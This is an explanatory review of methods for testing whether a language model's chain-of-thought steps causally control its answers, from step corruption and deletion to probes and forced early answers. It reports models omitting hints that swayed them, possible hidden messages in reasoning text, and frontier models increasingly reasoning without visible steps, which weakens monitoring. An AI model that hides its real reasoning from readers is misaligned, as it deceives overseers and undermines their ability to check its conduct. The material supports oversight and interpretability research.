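# Testing whether chain-of-thought steps causally control a language model's computation

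## What it means for a written step to control the answer

A chain of thought, or chain, is the reasoning text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Models write chains because a prompt asks for one or because their training rewarded it, and they often do better on multi-step problems with a chain than without one. A chain looks like a record of how the model got its answer, and many researchers treat it as one. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 217 of them, the methods or safety arguments would fail if the chain did not reflect the model's internal computation.

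Researchers can test part of this assumption. They change one step of the chain (usually a sentence or a line of calculation) and compare the altered chain with the clean chain, the text as the model wrote it. The running example is a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make a day? A typical chain has two steps, "16-3-4=9" and "9x2=18", and the answer is 18.

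Suppose we change the "9" in the first step to "11", delete everything after it and let the model continue. The model should answer 22 if it follows the chain, but still answer 18 if it gets its answer from the question regardless of the text in between.

### How a transformer writes a chain

Both outcomes are possible because of how a transformer, the standard design for large language models, handles text. This description follows *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more, and each layer adds something to each vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

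Within a layer, only one operation moves information between tokens, and that is attention. Stripped to its core, attention at token $i$ computes a weighted sum over that token and the ones before it:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at token $j$, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when the model's learned comparison gives token $j$ a high relevance score for token $i$. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the hidden state at "it" draws heavily on "chicken" and "road". The sum stops at $i$ because the model sets the comparison score for every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Information therefore flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

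After the last layer, the model converts the last token's final hidden state into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text. It writes the whole chain this way, then the answer.

In the egg example, changing "9" to "11" leaves every hidden state before that token unchanged, so any difference between the two runs arises at that token or after it. When the model writes its answer, it can still attend to the hidden states of the original question, so the architecture doesn't force the answer to depend on the "9".

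Writing out steps lets a model carry out more operations in sequence than a single forward pass allows. Within one pass, information only moves from lower layers to higher ones, so the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another. A result from the top layer can reach the lower layers only as a token. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, calls the chain a bottleneck because anything that must pass from one long stretch of sequential computation to the next has to go through the visible text. This is a strong reason to expect the steps to matter for a hard problem, but a weak one for two lines of arithmetic, which a large model may well finish in a single pass.

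### Two routes from question to answer

A causal diagram of chain-of-thought reasoning has three arrows: from the question to the steps, from the steps to the answer, and from the question directly to the answer. The third arrow represents influence that passes through the model's hidden states and doesn't depend on the content of the steps.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used this diagram to measure both routes. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and recorded the probability $p_h$ of the hinted option. Write $x$ for the plain question, $x_h$ for the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ for the chains that the model writes after each. The two effects are

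$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,].$$

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is added to the question but the original chain is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the question stays free of the hint but the chain is replaced with one written under the hint's influence. In the three small models tested, both effects were often present, and neither was larger in every case. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was a metadata tag that revealed the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was only a pattern of black squares marking the correct options in worked examples.

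The hidden state at the "9" depends on the token "9" and also, though the diagram doesn't show it, on everything that attention has gathered there from the question. So a model can use a step's position for computation even if the step's wording doesn't affect the answer. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which emitting meaningless filler tokens let models solve problems they had previously failed, though nostalgebraist points out that this happens only with special training. A test of causal reliance therefore has to target a step's content. A model causally relies on a step if changing that content changes the computation that produces the answer.

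Some steps appear not to control the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the answer logits at the end of each step in several families of reasoning models (models trained to write long chains). The models typically shifted sharply, often within a single step, from passing guesses to a stable and confident answer. Later steps did not change the answer's probability, and stopping after the shift shortened chains by up to 55% with negligible loss in performance. This is good evidence that the late steps added nothing to those runs, but it does not show what would happen if someone put an error into one of them.

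### Necessary steps and sufficient chains

"The answer depends on the step" can mean at least two things. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) formally define both in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapting definitions from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Let $q$ be the question, $y$ the correct answer, $A$ the model's answer and $S$ a chain of steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The notation $do(S)$ means that the experimenter sets the chain to $S$ by hand.

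Sufficiency belongs to a whole chain. Take a case where the model, with no chain or a bad one ($\bar S$), answers wrongly. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting $S$ would have put it right:

$$PS = P(A_{do(S)} = y \mid A \neq y, \bar S, q)$$

Necessity belongs to a single step. Take a case where the model answers correctly after its clean chain. Keep the steps before $s_t$, replace $s_t$ with a faulty version $\bar s_t$, and let the model write new later steps $s'_{>t}$. The probability of necessity is the chance that the answer is now wrong:

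$$PN = P(A_{do(s_{<t},\, \bar s_t,\, s'_{>t})} \neq y \mid A = y, S, q)$$

In the egg problem, the chain is sufficient if adding its two lines to the context changes the model's answer from, for instance, 20 to 18. The first step is necessary if the model no longer answers 18 when the 9 in that step is replaced with 11.

Both formulas condition on $q$, so the model always sees the question and may answer from it directly, without using the chain. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues simplify the definition of sufficiency by counting a chain as sufficient whenever it ends in the correct answer, which drops the requirement that the model would have failed without it. A model that gets 18 from the question alone passes that test with any chain that does not lead it to a different answer. The test is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside the model, but it works well for their aim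 of pruning wordy chains. In one setting on GSM8K, they cut the average chain from 8.1 steps to 2.0 while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%.

A step can fail the necessity test even though the model used it in the run without intervention, because the model may have redundant paths to the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the square root of 144. It might recall that 12 times 12 is 144, run a procedure for finding square roots and match the question to similar ones in its training data, all at once. If an experimenter blocks one path, another can still produce the answer.

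The definition also treats all wrong answers alike. In the egg example, 22 is much better evidence than 7 that the model relied on the altered step, because 22 follows from that step, whereas 7 might only mean that the odd text disrupted the model's computation.

### Reliance is a weaker claim than faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. Faithfulness is a stronger property than causal reliance, and much of the literature on chains of thought is about it.

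The best-known early result is in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains of thought gave reasons for the wrong options and never mentioned the pattern. Later studies planted explicit hints. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

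To sort out what goes wrong in such cases, Barez and colleagues split faithfulness into four requirements:

- **Causal relevance.** The steps matter to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its negation and the answer stays put, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion comes from the stated reasoning, and the reasoning is no cover for something else. If the egg prompt contained the false line "9x2=20" and the model copied it into its chain without comment, the written multiplication would not be the real reason for the 20.
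- **Completeness.** The chain discloses all the critical causes of the answer, though it need not match the internal computation piece by piece.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning meets normal standards such as logical correctness.

Barez and colleagues say the fourth condition, soundness, is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, yet they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. For testing, it seems best to set soundness aside. A model that miscalculates 16-3-4 as 11, writes that down and answers 22 has still relied on its chain and described its reasoning accurately.

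Causal reliance covers roughly the first requirement and part of the second. Barez and colleagues call chains that meet this standard "causal", meaning that their steps correspond to internal activity that measurably affects later steps and the answer. A causal chain may still omit other important influences, so it is not necessarily faithful.

The main dispute is over completeness. Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a chain unfaithful because it omits a hint, which they say several papers do, including the first version of the Barez paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025). They argue that a transformer's computation is spread over many components at once and a short text has to compress it, so an omission may show only that the account is incomplete. In their small models, at least 80% of chains were unfaithful by the hint test. When they replaced those chains with three dots, over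 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the text had influenced some of the answers. Sampling more chains also made a mention of the hint more likely in some cases. With the professor hint, one model mentioned the hint in at least one of 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time, but extra attempts made little difference with the metadata and black-square hints. Their automatic judge of what counts as a mention had a precision of only 36%, but the results of the three-dots test held when they kept only chains containing none of the hint's words.

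The 2026 version of the Barez paper accepts that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but argues that any notable degree of it is still dangerous. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava have shown that a hint can influence the answer through a chain that never mentions it, which means the answer causally relies on the chain. But a reader of that chain still does not learn why the model's reasoning favored that option, and it is hard to see how a hint that flipped the answer would not be a critical cause of it. They disagree even less about method, since both papers keep the hint test and recommend adding others, including tests that alter the chain and check whether the answer changes.

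nostalgebraist explains that faithfulness neither requires the answer to depend on the chain alone, with the direct arrow removed from the diagram, nor follows from it. On an easy question, a model may work out the answer in its hidden states and then produce both the chain and the answer from that same computation. The chain is then accurate, even though altering it wouldn't change the answer. The answer could also depend on the chain in an unexpected way, for instance through a message hidden in the wording while the visible argument is a decoy. The result of a reliance test, whether pass or fail, therefore doesn't prove whether the chain is accurate.

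### When the answer moves and the computation may not have

Even the modest claim of causal reliance is harder to establish than the egg example suggests. If altering the written step changes the answer from 18 to 22, that doesn't show that the model used the written 9 to get its original 18. It may have computed 18 directly from the question before writing anything. In the clean run, that result matches the one calculated from the written 9. The two conflict only in the altered run, where the model follows the text, perhaps because a late layer copies the nearest number into the multiplication. In that case, altering the step would change the output even though the step did not drive the computation behind the original answer.

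An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the 11, or it may have detected that 11 conflicts with 16-3-4 and recomputed. nostalgebraist compares the second case to a machine taking over a person's voice to say that everyone in France speaks Italian. If the person regains control just before naming the language of Paris, they may well say French.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) proposes to settle such cases by also looking inside the model. On its account, corrupting a step should disturb both the answer and the internal representations if the steps drive the computation, but might change only the answer if the steps are decorative. The second outcome is literally impossible, because the model computes its logits from the final hidden state, so a changed logit always means that some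 hidden state has changed. However, the answer can change while a particular summary of the hidden states, taken at a particular layer, stays the same. How informative that result is depends on what the summary can detect.

Three kinds of measure detect different effects of altering a step. Behavioural measures, which corrupt a step and score the answer, show whether and how much the output responds to the step's content. Representational measures, chiefly representational similarity analysis (RSA), show whether the model still treats the same problems as alike or different after the alteration. Trajectory measures, such as the directness of the path that hidden states take along the chain, show whether the shape of the processing has changed, whatever its content.

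## Checking first whether the model needs the written steps

A current model that must answer the egg problem with only a number will very likely write 18. If altering a step then leaves the answer at 18, this is unsurprising because the model didn't need the step. A test of causal reliance therefore starts by checking whether the model can answer without the chain. If it can, weak reliance is expected and tells us little about how the model uses its chain on problems it can't solve in a single pass.

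To check whether the model needs the written steps, a researcher can remove the chain altogether, cut it short at successive points, or look for the answer in the hidden states. The first two methods require only control over the start of the model's reply, but reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals.

### Accuracy with no chain

The tester runs every question twice, once normally and once with the model forced to answer without reasoning first. A reasoning model normally begins its reply with a marked-off block of reasoning, so in the forced run the tester closes that block immediately and writes the start of the answer line. The difference in accuracy between the two runs shows how much the written steps help.

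Writing out a chain of thought often improves a model's accuracy a great deal. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested five open models with and without a chain on seven benchmarks (sets of test questions with known answers). Average accuracy was 27.0% without a chain and 68.6% with one, but the effect varied widely. On ProsQA, where the model has to trace links between made-up categories, accuracy rose from near zero to over 94%. In four of the 35 pairings of model and benchmark, the chain lowered accuracy by at least five percentage points.

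On multiple-choice questions, some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. If the model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate $g$, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)g$, so

$$k = \frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

A no-chain accuracy of 40% on four-option questions therefore means that the model could answer only about 20% of them without the chain.

A score far below the guessing rate is also suspicious. ProsQA questions normally offer two categories, so blind guessing should get about half of them right. A score near zero suggests that many direct answers failed for some reason other than the missing chain, such as a format the scoring program could not read. Reading a few dozen raw answers would help check for this before concluding that the model needs its chain.

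Even a clear result from this check only suggests whether the written steps control the model's computation. A model that fails without a chain of thought may not need every step, or even the content of the steps. Models may also follow written steps on problems they can solve without them.

### Forced answers along the chain

To find out when the answer becomes available, the tester cuts the chain after each step and makes the model answer at once. Lanham and colleagues used the same operation in 2023 to test faithfulness. In the egg problem, the tester can cut before the first step, after "16-3-4=9", and after "9x2=18". If the forced answers are 18, 18 and 18, the model needed neither line. If they are 20, 18 and 18, it needed the first line but could do the multiplication without writing it out.

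In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied this to two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They cut each chain at paragraph breaks, closed the reasoning block, added the opening of an answer field and recorded the probabilities of the letters A to D. These probabilities show how the model's forced answer changes along the chain. Each cut requires one short extra run.

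A wrong forced answer is weak evidence that the model had no answer yet, because the sudden cut puts it in a situation it would not have produced itself. Boppana and colleagues saw this in smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the chain, even though the final answer remained just as readable from the hidden states. A correct forced answer is better evidence, especially if it stays the same over several cuts, because it shows directly that the model could do without the remaining text. It doesn't show that the model already had the answer before the cut, since it may have worked it out when forced to answer.

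### Finding the answer in the hidden states

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, treats a middle layer as if it were the last. It takes the hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, and applies the same conversion to logits that the model normally applies only after its final layer:

$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_t^{(\ell)})\big)$$

LN is the model's rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a hidden state into one score per vocabulary token. If "18" gets a high probability at a middle layer before the model has written any steps, the answer is decodable there. The logit lens requires no training, but it can only detect information that is in the format of the model's output.

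A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the final answer, from a model's hidden states. It can pick up information in other formats, but its success depends heavily on its design. Boppana and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from one token's hidden state. Its accuracy was 32%, where chance was about 28%. An attention probe, which learns which tokens to use and pools their hidden states, reached 88% on the same questions. With only the linear probe, they might have concluded that the hidden states didn't contain the answer.

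### Easy and hard questions in two large models

Boppana and colleagues used forced answers, attention probes and a text monitor on the same chains to predict the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the chain up to a given point and output the answer the first model had committed to, or "N/A" if there was none yet. They tested this on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up test of general knowledge, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

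On MMLU, probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain, long before the monitor could identify an answer. When asked about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe assigned over 90% probability to the same option throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy started much lower, and the probes, forced answers and monitor improved together.

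The team compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and of the monitor changed along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so about half of the difference remained on the hard questions. Hard benchmarks also contain easy items. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's chains on GPQA-Diamond, the probe or the forced answer was already correct about 60% of the time, more than two independent guesses would achieve.

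The gap between probe and monitor measures what the text leaves out, which concerns faithfulness. The early-stopping result is more relevant to causal reliance. The model could often stop once the probe was confident, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy.

In its chains, the model often seems to change course, with phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". These could be empty mannerisms, so the team compared chains in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90% with all the others. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains, such turns appeared in 2.0% of steps in the confident chains and 4.5% of steps in the rest. They were therefore about twice as common in the less confident chains, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts.

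It is even less clear whether a model reconsiders when its answer changes. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's prediction as in other ten-step windows. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and the results for both models changed substantially with the window length and the minimum size of a jump. Backtracking is therefore a reasonable sign that the model was uncertain about a question, but it doesn't show which step changed the answer.

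### How often the text and the readout disagree

Li and colleagues studied a similar question in nine smaller models (7 to 32 billion parameters) on seven benchmarks. At each step they recorded whether the logit lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3, and whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the chain so far. The two measures matched on 61.9% of steps on average. The match rate depended mostly on the task, and ranged from 4% for one model on ProsQA to over 90% for another on PrOntoQA, a test of simple logical deductions.

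The threshold of 0.3 matters little, since moving it anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 changed the average by less than 0.3 percentage points. Tracking the correct answer's token matters more, because the measure registers no commitment if a model settles early on a wrong answer. The logit lens also responds to what the model is about to write. In one of the paper's examples, a model derived the bound of 16 in a minimisation problem while the token's probability was still 0.00. The probability jumped to 1.00 one step later, when the model wrote that the minimum value was 16.

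The team classed 58.0% of the 168,302 mismatches it detected as confabulated steps, which it describes as text written after the model has settled on its answer. The criterion is looser than that description. A step qualifies if the two facts disagree and the token's probability changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next, even if the probability stays near zero. A step with a near-zero probability can qualify when a chain mentions the correct option while listing all the options, because the answer then counts as having appeared. About 85% of confabulated steps came from chains in which the logit lens was not two or more steps ahead of the text. In a closer look at 1,704 of these steps, the average probability was 0.85 and the model's answer never changed, so the description fits that sample. But 58.0% is best read as the share of mismatches in which the probability barely changed,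 and the share written after the model had settled on its answer may be smaller.

The paper also tests whether these steps causally affect the model's answers. In 1,733 chains, the team replaced the text of one confabulated step with text of the same length from a different problem's chain, left the rest in place and had the model answer again. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero ($p = 0.78$). The same replacement at a neighbouring or random step lowered accuracy by about two points. The team concludes that the model actively ignores the text of confabulated steps.

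The test supports only the narrower conclusion that, on average over these benchmarks, replacing one confabulated step does not make the answer worse. Later steps stayed in the context and may have contained the answer, which would explain why corrupting even a random step lowered accuracy so little. The average also hides opposite effects, since corrupting a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA and raised it by 9.7 points on a task about tracking shuffled objects. If the model ignored these steps, corrupting them should not have changed accuracy in either direction.

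### Tasks where the answer forms during the chain

Models do not always have the answer before they write the chain. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) probed language models on symbolic arithmetic problems where some variables depend on others. The models generally did not have the final answer when they finished reading the problem. The intermediate and final results became decodable while the models were writing the chain, as expected if the written steps carry the computation.

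This fits well with the results on GPQA-Diamond. MMLU mostly tests recall, and a model can retrieve a fact in one pass, but a long calculation needs more sequential operations than one pass allows.

Larger models need the written steps less. Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU questions on five models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. In the largest, a probe could decode the final answer almost immediately. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, probe accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain. How hard a question is therefore depends on the model.

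### Why decodable does not mean used

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain enough information to predict the answer, but the model may not have worked out the answer itself. A powerful probe could do some of the computation, for example by learning which kinds of question tend to have which answers.

Control tasks are meant to detect when a probe has learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. The tester trains the same probe on arbitrary labels that the model has no reason to represent but that the probe could learn from its input. For example, the tester can assign a random letter to each possible first word of a question and train the probe to predict that letter. If the probe does almost as well on this as on the real task, its accuracy on the real task mostly reflects its own capacity to learn. The difference between the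 two scores is the evidence that the model represents the answer.

Boppana and colleagues trained a copy of their attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28%, no better than chance. This control is weaker than it seems, because no probe can learn to predict random labels for new questions, however much it is able to compute. Their comparison of layers is more convincing. In DeepSeek-R1, the answer became decodable only from about layer 20 onwards, although the earlier layers also carry the words of the question. A probe that solved the questions by itself should have had some success in those layers too. In GPT-OSS, the probe did have some success in the first few layers, so it is harder to rule out that it solved the questions itself.

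Even if the answer is present before the first written step, the model may not use it. In the egg problem, "18" might be decodable that early while the final layers still compute the answer from the written 9. To find out whether the model uses the early 18, the experimenter has to intervene.

Li and colleagues deleted the part of a hidden state that points towards the answer token, then let the model generate a new response. In a 32-billion-parameter model on ProsQA, this switched the answer between right and wrong in 55% of cases at one layer. In another model of that size on GPQA-Diamond, it never did. The 55% figure comes from only 20 problems, and the team reported whichever of four deletion strengths had the largest effect. At the higher strengths, the output sometimes collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer word, so some answers may have changed because the deletion damaged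 the model, not because it removed a stored answer.

ProsQA also shows why no single check is enough. The models scored near zero without a chain, yet the logit lens often indicated an answer within the first step or two. Perhaps the models needed only the start of the chain, or their direct answers failed on format. The logit lens may also have picked up a category name the model was about to mention rather than its answer. Forcing the models to answer after the first step would help to distinguish these explanations. If the forced answers are mostly correct, the answer was available by then, but the logit lens is misleading if they are mostly wrong while it gives the correct token 80% probability.

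### Frontier models need the chain less

The models in these experiments are no longer the strongest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One AISI test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

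The trend appears to come from general improvements in how developers build models. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and developers try to lower it in every new generation. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence of this correlation.

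Wang and colleagues also found that some architectural changes help. One candidate is the looped transformer, which sends hidden states through the same layers several times and so fits more sequential operations into one forward pass. draganover cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra has this design.

Results on causal reliance can therefore go out of date. This year's model may be able to solve problems in a single pass that last year's model could solve only by writing out its steps. GSM8K, the source of the egg problem, is almost certainly too easy for a frontier model. Weak reliance on the chain there is no evidence that the same model would rely weakly on its chain for a problem that takes a specialist a day.

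### Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty

The most informative questions are those that the model reliably gets right with a chain and can't get right without one. Selecting them one by one is best, because every benchmark mixes easy and hard items. A tester might run each question ten times with the chain and ten times without it, then keep the questions that the model gets right at least nine times with the chain and no more often than by guessing without it. The runs used for selection should not count as results, because some questions pass by luck and their scores will move back towards the average when the tester runs them again.

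Generated problems make this check easier than fixed benchmarks do. The tester can extend the egg problem to eight or twelve dependent operations, with new random numbers each time, so the model can't have memorised the answer. The tester adds operations until accuracy without the chain falls to the guessing rate, but stops before accuracy with the chain drops too, because the model's own mistakes would then be mixed up with the effects of the alteration. With arithmetic, the tester also knows in advance which answer follows from each altered number.

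Forced answers then help to choose which step to alter. If they match the final answer from step 5 of 12 onward, the model may need step 3 but probably doesn't need step 9. Altering each gives a comparison within the same chain.

Including easy questions that the model can answer without a chain, and reporting them separately, also helps show what the measures look like when reliance on the chain is expected to be weak. If altering the chain changes the answer as often on easy questions as on hard ones, the model may be following whatever text is in its context, whether or not it needed that text to find the answer.

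## Altering a step and keeping the comparison fair

Once a tester has found questions that the model can't answer without its chain of thought, they still have to choose how to alter a step and what to do with the steps that follow it. Either choice can determine whether the answer changes, even for the same model on the same question.

### Six ways to alter a step

| Alteration | Example in the egg problem | What it tests |
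|---|---|---|
| Corrupt a value | "16-3-4=9" becomes "16-3-4=11" | Whether the answer follows the number in the step |
| Negate | "She sells the other 9" becomes "She doesn't sell the other 9" | Whether the answer depends on the claim |
| Delete | The line "16-3-4=9" disappears | Whether the model can do without the text |
| Paraphrase | "Taking 3 and 4 from 16 leaves 9" | Whether the wording matters when the meaning stays the same |
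| Insert | "Wait, she bakes with 6, not 4" | Whether the model takes up new content |
| Resample | The model writes a new line from the same point | Whether it matters that the model wrote this line and not another it might have written |

For arithmetic, corrupting a value is usually the most informative alteration, because the tester can predict a specific new answer, here 22. The insertion in the table also gives a specific prediction, 14. With deletion and resampling, the tester can't predict a particular answer and can only count how often the answer changes, and disruption may cause some of those changes. Negation is evidence against the old answer but often leaves several others possible. A paraphrase should not change the answer, so it is mainly useful as a control.

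### What to do with the later steps

Suppose the tester has changed "16-3-4=9" to "16-3-4=11". The next line of the clean chain is "9x2=18".

If the tester keeps that line, the model reads "18" just before it answers and will very likely answer 18, even if it originally used the 9 to write "9x2=18". Keeping the later steps blocks any influence the altered step would have through them, which may be most of its influence in a long calculation. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence against causal reliance. The replacement test by Li and colleagues had this weakness because it kept every later step. The design does suit the narrower question of whether the model uses an early step directly when it gives its answer.

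If the tester cuts the chain after the 11 and forces an answer, no later line restates the 18, so the answer shows more directly whether the model used the 11. But the model must then do all the remaining work in one pass. That is easy in this example. If a twelve-step chain is cut after the third step, however, the forced answer may be wrong with or without the corruption, and then the tester can't learn from the comparison whether the model used the corrupted step.

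The third option is to let the model write the rest of the chain itself. It may continue with "11x2=22", write "Wait, 16-3-4 is 9" and answer 18, or write "9x2=18" without commenting on the mismatch. This option captures all the alteration's effects, including those through later steps, and is closest to how the model normally works. But the answer now depends both on whether the model relies on the altered step and on whether it repairs it, so the tester also has to read the new text. If the model openly corrects the step before answering 18, that shows it processed the altered step. A silent return to 9 suggests instead that it got the 9 from the question.

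### The four tests of Lanham and colleagues

Many later designs build on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). They worked mainly with a 175-billion-parameter dialogue model and eight multiple-choice tasks, and sampled 100 chains for each question. The chains averaged four sentences.

The early-answering test forced the model to answer after each sentence of its chain of thought. In the added-mistakes test, a second language model wrote a faulty version of one sentence, and the tested model wrote the rest of the chain from there. In the paraphrase test, a language model reworded the first part of the chain without seeing the question, and the tested model again wrote the rest. The filler test replaced the whole chain with ellipses.

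For the first two tests, the team plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original chain the model had seen. The score is the area over this curve. It is 0 if the answer never changes and approaches 1 if it always changes.

| Task | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without and with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
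| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68%, 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59%, 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82%, 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88%, 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

On AQuA, the chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on the last three tasks in the table. On LogiQA, the chain raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the task ranked second in both tests. A chain can turn wrong answers into right ones about as often as the reverse, so comparing accuracy with and without a chain can miss the model's reliance on it.

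Added mistakes score higher than early answering on every task, but this doesn't show that a mistake has more effect than a cut. After an added mistake, the model writes the rest of the chain again with some randomness, so its answer might have changed even without the mistake. A tester can measure how often this happens by having the model rewrite the chain from the same point with the original sentence left in place.

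When a test uses multiple-choice questions, a tester who sees only the letter the model chose may not be able to tell that it followed an altered step. In one of the paper's examples, 30% of people in a fictional country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the altered chain said 20% instead of 24%, the model correctly derived 6%. But 6% was not among the options, so the model chose 4.67%, which was.

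Ellipses did not improve accuracy, so the extra computation that comes with more tokens did not explain why chains helped this model. Paraphrasing the chain left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against a hidden message in the wording. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning of each chain because the last sentences almost always state the answer, and the model could have copied it from a paraphrase. This also explains why the answer so often stays the same when the later steps are kept.

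### Deleting one step at a time

Deletion is the easiest alteration because nobody has to write a plausible error. In *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used it on both open models and models available only through a provider's interface. They removed one step at a time, put the question and the remaining steps into a new prompt, and asked for the answer. Removing a step changed Claude Opus 4.6-R's answers to 486 medical questions only 1.7% of the time. On GSM8K the figure was 4.8%, while small open models averaged 55%. They call steps like Claude's "decorative".

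One of its examples is the problem about Janet's eggs. Claude wrote two steps, a subtraction and a multiplication, and still answered 18 when either was removed. A model that fully relied on its chain could give the same result, because the second step alone states that 9 times $2 is $18, and the first step alone gives the 9, which the model only has to double. The small model Qwen3-0.6B did fail without its subtraction step, answering 32, the price of all 16 eggs.

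Redundancy is a further problem in longer chains. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote seven steps for the same question, and the last three only restated earlier ones. If two steps both contain the 9, deleting only one leaves the 9 in the other, so each step appears unnecessary even if the model needs at least one of them to answer.

Basu and Chakraborty answer this objection with a second test, in which they show the model a single step and ask for the answer. On the medical questions, Claude recovered its original answer in 89% of these trials. They argue that a model that needed to combine several steps could not do this. However, the prompt also contained the question, so a model that doesn't need the chain will pass anyway, as with the sufficiency test of Yu and colleagues. The result doesn't show what the model did with the steps in the original run.

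A better way to handle redundancy is to alter steps in groups. The tester can change every appearance of the 9 to 11, or delete them all. Testing every possible group is impractical because a 20-step chain has over a million subsets, but changing one value everywhere it appears takes only one altered run per value.

Influence can also be spread over many steps without any obvious repetition. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) collected 40 chains in which a model followed a misleading hint and never mentioned it. They gave the model the same questions without the hint, added a growing portion of each chain, and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually along the chain. Deleting any one of those sentences would probably have too small an effect to notice.

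### Inserting a step with a predicted effect

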